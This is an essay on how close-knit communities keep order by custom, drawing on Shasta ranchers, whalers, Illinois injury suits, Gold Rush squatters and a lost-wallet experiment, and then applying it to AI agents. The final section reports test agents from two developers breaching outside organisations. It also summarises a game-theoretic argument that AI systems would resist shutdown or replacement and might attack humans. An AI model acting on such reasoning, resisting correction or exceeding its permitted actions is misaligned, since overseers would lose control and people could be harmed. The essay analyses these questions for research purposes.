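The earlier cases may illustrate all three. Cowboys who branded mavericks before the roundup were behaving strategically, and no custom stopped them as the range filled up. O'Hara's neighbour in Shasta County would hardly take money for his corn, although cash was the simplest way to settle, and a moral tradition about neighbours seems the most likely reason. The ranchers' mistaken belief that on open range "the motorist buys the cow" is an example of poor information, although here everybody shared the mistake. The belief survived even though,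 according to Astral Codex Ten, one couple with too little liability insurance lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle on open range.

Posner also explains why norms may be slow to change. A few legislators who meet regularly can rewrite a statute, but a norm changes only when many people, reacting more or less unconsciously to one another's conduct, begin to react differently. The advantage of a norm is that everyone who lives under it directly helps make it.

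Posner concludes that under many plausible conditions legislatures and courts produce better rules than groups do. The cases give that claim mixed support. Posner himself explains that economists distrust statutes because an interest group gains enough from a favourable law to pay for lobbying, while each ordinary citizen loses too little to resist. Wyoming's Maverick Law is an example, since cattlemen dominated the legislature that passed it.

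His article also describes three indirect signs that a rule is efficient. Rational people may have chosen it in conditions where they would choose well, it may have beaten other rules in a competition that favours good ones, or it may fit an economist's model of efficient behaviour. Nearly all of Ellickson's evidence is of the last kind, which is the easiest to find after the fact.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) surveyed the field and called both a general framework for norms and systematic empirical study "surprisingly difficult". Ellickson later put his claim a little more cautiously, in a passage quoted in *Among the Tribes of Shasta County*, saying that a close-knit group "tries to create, through custom and law", the land rules that cost it least. "Tries" allows for failure, and including law makes it harder to say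 what custom achieves by itself.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Ellickson found that American law professors routinely broke copyright law by photocopying articles for their classes, but did not copy large parts of books. He explains that authors earn little or nothing from articles and are glad to have readers, while professors who write books earn royalties. The publishers lose in both cases, but they are outsiders. This is some of his better evidence, because the custom stops at about the point where professors would start to hurt one another. The fit is imperfect, since professors also refrain from copying books by people outside universities. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a single rule for all books may be easier to follow.

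Lobster gangs and cattlemen's associations harm outsiders by excluding them, but this can still increase the total welfare of members and outsiders combined. Suppose that a lobster ground yields $400,000 a year however many boats fish it, and that a boat costs $20,000 a year to run. Ten local boats make a combined profit of $200,000. If five boats come in from another harbour, the combined profit of all fifteen falls to $100,000. The locals lose about $133,000 and the newcomers gain only about $33,000, so excluding the newcomers saves $100,000 overall.

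Suppose instead that the ground is rich enough for each extra boat to add $30,000 to the catch. The fifteen boats clear $250,000, which is $50,000 more than the ten did alone. The locals still lose about $33,000, because they share the ground with more people. They have a reason to cut the newcomers' traps in both cases, but in the second, excluding the newcomers makes people as a whole poorer. Lobsters have boomed along the Maine coast, so the second case may not be rare.

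The cattlemen's notice on the Musselshell protected the herds already there at the expense of anyone who came later. Settlers bore other costs, such as fencing their crops against cattle that they did not own, and the tribes had lost the land altogether. (Posner would not call the associations' formal rules norms, because he leaves out rules that an organisation deliberately issues.)

These harms are not evidence against the hypothesis, which covers only what members do for one another. Two groups could each keep the customs that suit them best and still fight when they meet, as settlers and Maori did in Taranaki. But the harms weaken any argument that uses the hypothesis to justify letting groups govern themselves. Ellickson did not make that argument, and he warned that a group's norms can harm outsiders more than they benefit members.

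The answer depends largely on who counts as a member of the group. Yngvesson notes that Ellickson sometimes seems to include even the motorists who hit cattle on the highway. Her doubts about the ranchette owners' influence suggest that they were outsiders. If so, the ranchers' customs could have served ranchers at the ranchette owners' expense, and the hypothesis would still hold.

### Did whalers run out of whales?

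Whalers' customs determined who owned a whale but never limited how many they killed. This could be a failure of the hypothesis that a group's norms maximize its members' welfare, because whalers shared in the harm when whales became scarce.

Friedman's review in Reason argues that two captains can both gain by agreeing on who owns a contested whale, but a limit on the catch helps only if nearly everyone keeps it. Suppose that 100 ships hunt the same stock, and that a ship that spares a whale gives up $3,000 now but adds $5,000 to the fleet's later catches, or $50 for each ship. If k ships each spare a whale, each of them gains 50k − 3,000 dollars. These ships lose money until 60 have joined, and even then each would do better to keep hunting while the others held back.

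Ellickson had two answers of his own. A quota requires scientific knowledge of how whales breed and monitoring of catches around the world, which a trade association or legal system could manage better than custom. The New Englanders may also have preferred a quick kill because they feared that whalers from Japan or the southern United States would take whatever they left. Both answers are plausible, but together they make almost any catch consistent with the hypothesis.

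It is also unclear how much damage whalers did. Friedman wrote that they hunted one species after another to near extinction, and many historians have blamed the industry's decline partly on a shortage of whales. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, checked this by comparing biologists' estimates of the original stocks with the number of whales killed, which they worked out mainly from the oil that ships brought home:

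| Stock | Original number | Killed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whales | 1.8 to 2.4 million | 184,000 to 331,000, from 1805 to 1900 | Little sign of harm |
| California gray whales | 15,000 to 20,000 | About 8,200, not counting calves | Badly reduced, later recovered |
| Western Arctic bowheads | About 30,000 | About 18,700 before the First World War | About 3,000 left by 1915 |

Whalers killed an estimated 8 to 18 per cent of the original sperm whale stock over 96 years. The average sperm whale also yielded as much oil at the end of the period as at the start, whereas heavy hunting should have left younger and smaller animals. The stock estimates are rough, because biologists derive them partly from models of the food supply. If the true stock was half the lower estimate, the highest count of kills would be 37 per cent of the stock.

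The American fleet began to shrink in the late 1850s, and the decline sped up after 1860. In the western Arctic, the catch for a given effort was erratic but showed no clear downward trend before the 1880s, when hardly any New Bedford ships still went there. The price of whale oil, after inflation, fell during the decline, although a shortage of whales should have raised it. The price is weaker evidence than the catches, because falling demand could have hidden a shortage. Davis and colleagues conclude that the industry's decline began before whales were seriously scarce, though they accept that whales may have become warier and so more expensive to catch.

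If they are right, sperm whalers had little need of a quota, so its absence does not count against the hypothesis. The same argument does not cover bowheads and gray whales. Ellickson's point about monitoring the whole world's catch explains why nobody set a quota for bowheads, but it poorly explains the lack of one for grays. From the mid-1840s, crews hunted grays in the shallow bays of Baja California where the whales gave birth. Nearly all the whales they killed there were females, and most of the orphaned calves starved. Crews even killed calves to draw the mothers within harpoon range.

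Whalers could have followed a custom against this without counting the whales, and ships in the same few bays could have watched one another. But gray whales gave poor oil and hunting them was only winter work, so the whalers may not have cared whether the herd lasted. They gave up the hunt in the 1870s, probably because too few whales were left and the oil was too cheap to make it worthwhile.

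## Strangers, newcomers and large losses

Most of the losses that Shasta County's residents settled by custom were small, and the people on each side expected to meet again. When a car hits a cow, the loss is usually larger, and the driver and the cow's owner usually don't expect to meet again. The loss can be too large to settle with fence work or a load of hay. In April 1986 a station wagon hit a cow near Susanville, in the next county to the east, and ran head-on into an oncoming truck. The crash killed four people from Victorville, in southern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986).

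### When a car hits a cow

Shasta ranchers mistakenly believed that on open range a motorist who hit a cow had to pay for it. Astral Codex Ten reports that when such cases reached court, ranchers either settled or lost, and complained that the lawyers didn't understand the law. Most settled, on their lawyers' advice, so there were few rulings to correct the mistake.

In *Harold Shively et al. v. Dye Creek Cattle Company* (1994), a California appeal court held that open-range law does not remove a cattle owner's duty to take ordinary care. A car had hit a bull on Highway 44, where the road crossed unfenced federal land that the ranch had a permit to graze. The ranch argued that it owed motorists no duty, and that nobody could point to anything it had done wrong, such as driving cattle near the road or leaving a gate open. The Shasta ranchers' view would have been closer to the law in Oregon.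 The Bulletin's *Open range law shields Eastern Oregon ranch from cattle collision lawsuit* (2024) reports that an appeal court there rejected a suit over a 2019 crash on an interstate highway because the ranch owed the driver and passenger no duty.

The ranchers' dislike of lawsuits also weakened when the other party was a stranger. Ellickson thought Bob Moquet departed from local norms. But according to Yngvesson, Ellickson did not find Moquet's small claims against motorists entirely inappropriate, because the defendants were truckers, "strangers from another subculture". Motorists could not easily organise against the ranchers.

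A simple calculation separates the two things that change on the highway. Suppose a victim has a chance p of winning damages L, would pay C to sue, and would lose goodwill worth W by doing so. Suing pays when

pL > C + W.

A victim who loses $400 worth of hay and has a 90 per cent chance of winning, with $300 in costs, expects to gain $60 by suing, so he would sue a stranger but not a neighbour whose help is worth more than $60 to him. If the loss is $100,000 and the costs are $20,000, he expects to gain $70,000, and few neighbours' help is worth that much. (One couple did lose $100,000 after a collision, but the other figures are invented.) Strangers should therefore sue over fairly small losses, and neighbours over very large ones. The first prediction fits Moquet's claims, but the second fits the evidence from Illinois poorly.

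### Injuries in an Illinois county

For *The Oven Bird's Song*, Engel (1984) studied a farming county of 20,000 to 30,000 people, which he called Sander County, from 1978 to 1980. He sampled a fifth of the civil cases opened there in 1975 and 1976, interviewed the parties to 66 of them, and spoke at length to 71 well-placed residents, including ministers, farmers, judges and a barber. Trautner, in *Insiders, Outsiders, Injuries, and Law*, counts the article among the first empirical studies to show that community norms shape how people use law.

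Residents who complained to Engel that people were "sue happy" meant those who sued over injuries, though very few did. The county of 25,000 had about 1.45 injury suits a year for every 1,000 residents, compared with 13.7 contract suits, most of them over unpaid debts. Yet Engel heard nobody call the creditors greedy, while even a minister who sued after a fall at a school caused resentment.

Long-time residents viewed injuries and unpaid debts differently. Farm work was dangerous, and they thought a careful person could avoid most injuries and ought to bear the rest. They also thought money was something one earned. But a debtor had broken a promise, and people who lent, sold and traded labour on trust depended on promises. One farmer who had sold meat to neighbours for 20 years without sending a bill said he had never lost a dime. Neighbours did not necessarily disapprove of creditors who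 used force to collect.

Insiders sometimes absorbed very large losses. A farmer's wife fell down a neighbour's basement stairs because of a badly installed door, fractured her skull and permanently lost her sense of smell. The hospital bills alone came to about $2,500. The neighbour's insurer paid $1,000, and the couple never considered asking for more. Another woman, whose child had died in a car accident, accepted $12,000 without filing a claim. She was sure that a lawsuit would have brought more, but her family meant to stay in the county and she knew that people there disapproved of lawsuits.

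These families evidently valued goodwill highly, but they may also have avoided suing because local juries, which included many farmers, distrusted injured plaintiffs and awarded them little, so p and L were low as well. One leading trial lawyer said he avoided trying injury cases in the county whenever he could. Both explanations come from the same custom, since the jurors were the neighbours who disapproved of the suits. Engel's evidence cannot show how much each explanation mattered.

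Most of the people who did sue were geographically or socially distant from those they sued. In at least half of the 15 injury cases in Engel's sample, the two sides lived in different counties or states. In others they lived close together but had little to do with one another. A Mexican immigrant, hurt as a bystander in a bar fight, sued the tavern's owner because he had lost wages and saw no other way to recover them. His wife worried that people would say "our kind of people" were only after money. In another case, a trash container fell on a five-year-old girl behind a car showroom. Her parents, whom even their next-door neighbours avoided, sued for $150,000 and settled for $3,000. The mother later regretted the suit, but noticed that warning signs had since gone up beside such containers.

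Engel described a version of this accident to residents and asked what the parents would do. The residents agreed that an established family would blame itself for not watching the child, while newcomers, especially factory workers, would probably demand compensation. These answers show only what people expected of one another and may reflect prejudice as well as experience, but they fit the files. Only one of the 15 cases went to trial, so the court mainly gave outsiders a way to make the other side listen, which insiders could already do without it.

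The customs were also weakening. Earlier in the century, 15 or 20 farmers threshed one another's grain together. By the late 1970s each farmer had his own machinery, and the number of farms had fallen by more than a third in 20 years. Neighbours therefore had less cooperation to withdraw as a punishment in the repeated game.

### Avoidance in a suburb, complaints in a city

Neighbours with weaker ties do not necessarily take their disputes to court. For *The Moral Order of a Suburb* (1988), the sociologist M. P. Baumgartner spent about a year in a suburb of New York City that she called Hampton. Middle-class residents there rarely confronted a neighbour who annoyed them. They put up with the nuisance, saw less of the person, or complained quietly to a town official. She called this "moral minimalism" and traced it to a way of life in which families moved often, had friends scattered over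 a wide area and did not depend on the people next door.

Her working-class residents, who tended to have relatives and old friends nearby, quarrelled more openly, which counts against any simple rule that close ties keep the peace. A suburban homeowner has little power over a neighbour but also little to fear from him, and either can wait for the other to move, so avoidance is easy in Hampton. It would not have helped John Woodbury, because the cattle could still reach his alfalfa. Class and ties went together in Hampton, so the comparison cannot show which of them made people willing to argue.

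New York residents can report a neighbour by calling the city's 311 line. In *Contested Boundaries* (2016), Joscha Legewie and Merlin Schaeffer identified complaints about neighbours, such as noise, blocked driveways and drinking in public, among 4.7 million requests made to the line in 2010. They located the edges between areas where different ethnic and racial groups lived, using a method borrowed from software that finds edges in photographs. The population changed abruptly from one block to the next at some edges and gradually over several blocks at others.

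Complaints were most common around the blurred edges between groups. Legewie and Schaeffer suggest that sharp edges are settled, while along blurred ones each group can feel that the other is intruding. If so, the trouble comes more from uncertainty about whose customs apply than from diversity itself. However, complaints are only an indirect sign of conflict. Residents of a mixed block may have the same quarrels as everyone else, but phone the city because they don't know their neighbour well enough to knock. Custom fails in the same places under both explanations, but only the first implies more quarrels.

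### Squatters in Gold Rush California

People have more reason to fight over a farm than over a blocked driveway. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, a draft paper by Clay (2005), examines what happened in California when nobody could say who owned the land. Spain and Mexico had granted about 750 large tracts, covering more than 12 million acres of the best coastal and valley soil, and the owners used them mainly as cattle ranches. In 1848 the United States took over California and promised to respect property there. The population then rose from 15,000 to 265,000 in four years with the Gold Rush.

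From 1851, anyone claiming a grant had to prove it to a federal commission, whose decisions could be appealed as far as the Supreme Court. Owners filed 813 claims, and the process took 17 years on average. If the courts rejected a grant, the land would become public, and a settler already living there could expect to buy 160 acres for $200, or $1.25 an acre. Thousands of acres of good land were therefore claimed both by people with Mexican grants and by settlers who hoped the courts would reject those grants. Many squatters also believed that a "higher law" entitled American citizens to land.

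Either side could have paid to remove the risk through an enforceable contract, and Clay asks why owners and squatters so rarely did. One possible reason is disagreement about the owner's chances in court, which would be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that 160 acres are worth $1,600 with a clear title, the owner is 90 per cent sure that the courts will confirm his grant, and the squatter thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The owner wants at least $1,440 for his claim. The squatter will pay at most $800, because he can buy from the government if the grant fails, so they cannot agree on a price. Buyers also had trouble raising the money, since a purchase typically cost more than $1,000 and lenders charged 2 to 4 per cent a month.

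Coase thought that the law had to settle who held a right before people could trade it, and here the law took 17 years to do so. In the meantime, owners could ask a court to evict squatters. Evicting one man cost between $18.60 and $218, and evicting thirty cost $700 in one case. One district court ruled against the owner in 10 of 47 cases. After a squatters' club occupied a meadow in Santa Cruz County, the landholder found that every juror belonged to the Squatters' League.

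Landowners who won in court could not always remove squatters. In 1861 squatters on the Chabolla grant refused to leave although the Supreme Court had upheld the owner's title. They armed themselves with guns and a cannon and marched through San Jose, and the sheriff's posse deserted him. Clay warns that letters and newspapers recorded armed clashes but seldom mentioned squatters who left quietly, so violence was probably less typical than the surviving accounts suggest.

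The squatters cooperated well with one another. Their clubs, like those of the Iowa farmers who protected each other's claims on federal land, could fill a jury or make a sheriff back down. But the Iowans were holding off later arrivals until a government sale, while the Californians faced an owner with papers. The squatters and the owners each had their own norm and no reason to accept the other's. Disputes over the right to valuable ground also ended in gunfire in Johnson County, Wyoming, and on the pier at Matinicus.

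### Strangers who keep a rule anyway

Strangers have done badly in the cases so far, but most people walk past unlocked gardens and parked bicycles every day without taking anything. The repeated game doesn't explain this restraint when they will never see the owner. One large experiment measured how far such restraint goes.

For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, hotel, police station or similar place that he had found the wallet on the street and was in a hurry, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a grocery list, a key and three business cards with an email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

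On average across the countries, 40 per cent of employees reported a wallet without money, and 51 per cent reported one with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet | Share of wallets reported |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Americans asked to predict the results expected people to report wallets with more money less often. The researchers suggest that people reported them more often because keeping a wallet feels more like theft the more it contains, and they do not want to think of themselves as thieves. Concern for the owner also played a part. In the same three countries, wallets with a key, which is useful only to the owner, were about nine percentage points more likely to bring an email than wallets without one.

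Some employees may have feared for their jobs, since they were at work and someone had just watched them take the wallet. The researchers found little sign that colleagues or security cameras explained the effect of money. Reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland, but these country rates are less reliable than the effect of money, because they depend on how people in each place handle lost property. When Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in China and went back for the wallets, they recovered most of them, including many that nobody had emailed about.

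In a smaller case from Sander County, a flight attendant spilled hot coffee on a resident's legs during an out-of-state trip, permanently discolouring her skin. She refused to see a lawyer and settled with the airline for her medical bills and the cost of the week's holiday she had missed. Her doctor told Engel that she had said, "We don't do that." A lawsuit would not have made any neighbour pay and need not have involved local jurors.

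### Which condition does the work

| Case | Expect to meet again? | Shared norm? | Loss | Means of punishing | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta trespass | Yes | Yes | Small | Gossip, self-help | Custom |
| Shasta collisions | No | No | Often large | Courts | Insurers and lawyers |
| Sander County injuries, insiders | Yes | Yes | Sometimes large | Gossip | Victim bears most of it |
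| Sander County injuries, outsiders | Often not | Partly | Sometimes large | Courts | Suit, then small settlement |
| Hampton | Not for long | Yes | Small | Little | Avoidance |
| California squatters | Yes | No | Very large | Courts, guns | Lawsuits, some violence |
| Lost wallets | No | Probably | Small | Almost none | About half report |

Only the wallet experiment varied any of these conditions at random. It varied the amount at stake, and a larger loss made people more considerate. But the experiment tested whether people would keep a stranger's property, so it is little evidence of how victims of trespass or injury decide whether to forgive. The evidence on victims is mixed. Ellickson found that people with unusually large trespass losses were more likely to ask for money, while insiders in Sander County put up with losses far larger than that of an eaten hayfield. In highway accidents,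 the effect of a loss's size cannot be separated from the effect of dealing with a stranger, because the largest losses nearly always involve strangers.

Expecting to meet again is hard to separate from knowing the same rules, since people who stay in a place learn its customs. The exceptions suggest that shared rules matter more than the repeated-game explanation allows. The woman with the burned legs and many of the employees with wallets followed a norm even though they did not expect to meet the other person again. Owners and squatters lived on the same land for years, and meeting often gave them more occasions to fight. This evidence is only suggestive, because the squatters also had far more at stake than the employees with wallets.

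Neighbours who have known each other for a long time can usually punish each other as well. Frank Ellis comes closest to an exception, since he knew the custom and stayed for nine years but did not need his neighbours. But nobody can tell from his conduct whether he acted as he did because he had no reason to fear them or because he cared less than other people about being fair.

Conscience is the main reason left in the wallet experiment, where the others are mostly absent, but it probably depends partly on them. The coffee victim who refused to sue came from a county where neighbours had disapproved of such suits for generations. If people learn restraint among those who can punish them and still show it where nobody can, a custom may keep working for some time after the conditions that produced it have disappeared.

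## Whether the conditions for neighbourly norms hold between AI systems and humans

Ranchers could keep order by custom because they knew one another, remembered past conduct, could punish a breach and needed each other's help. People now share the internet, and some of their business, with AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Agents can trespass too, and whether custom could restrain them depends on who counts as the neighbour, which could be the AI system itself, the developer that built it, or the user who gave it the task.

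### The steer and its owner

In most respects, an AI system today is more like a steer than like the steer's owner. When a steer ate a neighbour's hay in Shasta County, people telephoned its owner and judged him by what he did next.

A rancher is the same person from year to year, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once and routinely replaces old versions with new ones. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies that share the same goals and can coordinate amount to a single decision-maker. If so, a victim who blocks one copy out of ten thousand barely punishes that decision-maker.

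A language model also keeps no record of past dealings unless the software around it stores one, so an experimenter can easily supply or withhold its memory, which a rancher cannot do to a neighbour. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some met the same opponent throughout. In the other condition, the researchers told the model that its opponents would change and gave it no history of any particular one.

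Reputation depends on a name that stays with whoever earned it. Outsiders usually know an AI agent by its product or company name, and some programs, such as web crawlers, can change the name they give. A bad reputation therefore tends to fall on the developer, if anyone can tell who that is.

Humans cannot effectively retaliate against an AI system either. Under current law an AI system owns nothing, so nobody can fine it, and its owner may delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would add little deterrence, because a system whose goals differ from its owner's can already expect its owner to shut it down.

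| Condition | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Weak, with many copies and frequent replacement | Strong | Strong, but often hidden from outsiders |
| Memory | Only what the software stores | Strong | Strong |
| Reputation | Mostly attaches to the product | Strong | Weak if nobody knows who the user is |
| Exposure to retaliation | Only its owner can easily punish it | Lawsuits, regulators, lost customers | Lawsuits, a closed account |
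| Need for the injured party's help | None in particular | Slight for most individuals | Varies |
| Equality of power | Its owner can switch it off | Far stronger than most individuals | Often roughly equal |

The developer of an AI system has a lasting identity and can be punished, as custom requires. But it resembles Frank Ellis, who had his own ranch hands and did not need his neighbours. A company with millions of customers loses almost nothing when one person stops dealing with it, so courts, regulators and large customers have more influence over it than gossip does.

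### Who noticed, and who could act

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

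At the end of July another developer, Anthropic, itself disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, about three months before the disclosure.

A Shasta County rancher who found a stray steer could read its brand and call the owner. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, and only OpenAI could stop them. Nobody had any reason to punish 700 agents individually. The consequences fell on OpenAI, which paused part of its training for two weeks and, as Axios reported in September, faced an inquiry by a US senator.

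Both developers reported what they had found. Custom in Shasta County worked less well when an owner was dishonest. Tom Hailey had a salt block as evidence that Curtis McCall had lied, but someone harmed by an AI agent may have no such physical evidence and may depend on the developer's records to learn what happened.

### Brands for agents

Cattlemen whose herds mixed on the open range relied on brands and on laws that required people to register their brands. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, wants something similar for AI. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should be and neglects the institutions that make and apply them. She discusses a register of the most advanced models, a system for registering and identifying agents, and regulatory markets, in which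 private regulators would compete to provide oversight under government supervision.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also calls for tools outside the agent to govern its dealings with other people and institutions. An AI Frontiers article that followed a workshop in August 2026 proposes IDs that would let people trace harm to a responsible party, and "deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release. It also considers restrictions within the financial system to stop rogue agents from acquiring large amounts of money. Kolt's (2026) article on AI agents in the *Notre Dame Law Review* likewise emphasises visibility and liability.

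As with trespassing cattle, a smaller penalty can deter when the offender is more likely to be caught. Suppose an operator gains $200 when its agent takes data that a site has refused to share. A $500 penalty is too small to deter the operator if the site can trace only one such agent in five, but large enough if agent IDs let it trace nine in ten.

An ID helps only if the operator has registered the agent and the agent uses the ID, and an agent that has escaped from a test may meet neither condition. Registration would also move these dealings away from neighbourly custom and towards law. That is not a serious objection, because custom often depended on law in the earlier cases, from recorded deeds in Shasta County to brand registers on the Plains. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) still leaves open which institutions markets full of agents would need.

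### How language models play repeated games

Agents will often deal with one another without a person watching, so it also matters whether they respond to each other's conduct as neighbours do. Researchers have tested this mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. GPT-4 was much less forgiving. After a single defection it defected for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating, which is the same harsh rule used to derive the repeated-game formula.

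Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did as well as the best of these, and sometimes better. Much like a good Shasta neighbour, they tended to cooperate first, retaliate when provoked and then forgive, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

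These results may not carry over from one model to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies and generations still differ in how much they cooperate. A person who has learned to trust one agent therefore knows little about whether its successor will cooperate.

Shared resources have proved harder for language models than two-player games. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the best-known test, GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a fishery for twelve simulated months. Each month they harvest and then talk, and the stock regrows. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish and whatever is left doubles each month, up to 100 tons. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each take 12, the lake starts the second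 month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and it is empty by the end of the third.

Most groups of models in GovSim failed to preserve their shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models not reasoning about the long-term effects of their harvests. This is probably not the whole explanation, because *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

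*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a later version of the fishery in which five agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for overfishing, transfer fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest setting, the fishery cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. Cattlemen on the Musselshell were similarly reluctant to act against their own members, though they had no trouble turning newcomers away. The researchers could steer the agents towards or away from sacrificing a member, which suggests that the agents' reluctance was not a fixed trait.

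Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models can form a convention without anyone in charge. They paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The populations settled on a shared name, and they favoured some names over others even when the individual agents started without a preference. A small committed minority could overturn an established choice.

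In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such games in training. They also argued that the rules biased the result, because two agents who matched then cut their lists down to the matching word. Ashery et al. replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is standard in such experiments, including those with people. That is a fair answer on the rules, but it does not show that the models would form a convention in a situation unlike any they had read about.

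Agents can also agree without sharing a norm. Five agents might leave the same amount of fish in the lake because they are copies of one model, without expecting anything of each other. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore removes possible causes of a norm one at a time, taking away the agents' chance to learn from one another and, separately, the effects of reputation and partner choice. This is a better test than looking for agreement, because a custom that survives without any of these probably came from training rather than from the agents' dealings with one another.

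### Creatures too weak to be feared

In the prisoner's dilemmas and in GovSim, the players have equal power. The philosopher David Hume thought that justice depended on something like that equality. In *Of Justice*, first published in 1751, he argued that people value the rules of justice only for their usefulness. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, nobody would need rules about property.

Hume then imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice. *Hume on Resentment* traces this to his view that a society requires a degree of equality, and that the conventions that create rights and duties come from members who are roughly equal. Hume remarked that Europeans' superior strength had tempted them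 to put Native Americans in the same position as these creatures. The native farmers who gave up Okommakamesit to the English and their cattle were much in that position.

The repeated game gives the same result. Suppose that the stronger side does just as well after a breakdown as it did under cooperation, so P = R. Cooperating for ever is then worth R + dR/(1 − d), and cheating is worth

T + dR/(1 − d),

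which is more than cooperating pays by exactly T − R. The gap does not depend on d, so no amount of concern for the future closes it. If P is greater than R, the gap is wider. With the ranchers' figures of T = 5 and R = 3, the weight on the future that the stronger side needs rises like this:

| Stronger side's payoff after a breakdown (P) | Threshold for d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
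| 3 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

For now, humans are the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein point out that people could switch GPT-4 off at once if it did not do what they wanted. An owner usually gains by replacing a disappointing system with a better one, so P is greater than R and the owner has no self-interested reason to keep a bargain with the old system. If AI systems became much stronger than people, they would likewise have no self-interested reason to keep a bargain with humans.

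The weaker side can change the result by making a breakdown worse for the stronger side, which lowers P, or by making cooperation more valuable to it, which raises R. If P stays at 3 and R rises from 3 to 4, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein hope mainly to raise R. They consider future AI systems that are about as capable as people but have different goals from their owners. An owner has good reason to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of his goals with one that shares 80 per cent, and the system has good reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once it has been shut down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a choice between attacking and leaving the other side alone, with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, which are the ranchers' payoffs multiplied by a thousand. But a rancher whose neighbour cheats can retaliate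 next season, while a successful attack here disables the other side for good. Because there is no next round, each side does better to attack.

They argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve this. Humans would lose about as much as the AI system gained, and they could not credibly promise to honour the right as AI grew more capable. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for work on a vaccine. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each such deal, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

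That figure leaves out any preference for gains now over gains later. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean that more deals are needed, but this is true only if d, the value of the next deal relative to the current one, is very close to 1. An endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, so no number of deals is enough. Frequent trade makes the condition much easier to meet. With one deal a day, a party that values next year at about 80 per cent of this year would keep the peace, but with one deal a year it would need to value the two years almost equally. The payoffs are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the argument works only if trade is either very frequent or very profitable.

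Even when trade is worth more than war, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights in law would help by signalling that humans intended to cooperate.

They also consider the objection, drawn from Ellickson's book, that people and AI systems might develop the necessary rights by custom, without a change in the law, if cooperation benefits both. They reply that Ellickson limited his claim to small communities whose members keep dealing with one another, and that an economy full of AI would be complex, widespread and impersonal. Judges would also keep treating AI systems as property as long as the law classified them that way. The reply fits the evidence on strangers, who settled their larger disputes through insurers and lawyers far more often than established neighbours did.

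Trade requires humans to have something to sell. Suppose an hour of an AI system's time is worth $1,000 in research, and it can repair a server in one hour while a person needs ten. The system still gains by paying the person anything under $1,000 for the repair, or just under $100 an hour, even though it works ten times faster. This stops working if the system has time to spare for every task, or if it runs short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that giving rights to AI systems strong enough to win a conflict at almost no cost would make no difference, because humans would die either way.

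Unequal power would change the terms of peace long before that point. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting and will accept any deal that gives it more. If the AI side's chance of winning were 95 per cent, it would expect 76 per cent from fighting and the humans would expect 4 per cent. Both would still prefer a deal, but humans might have to accept one that left them little more than 4 per cent.

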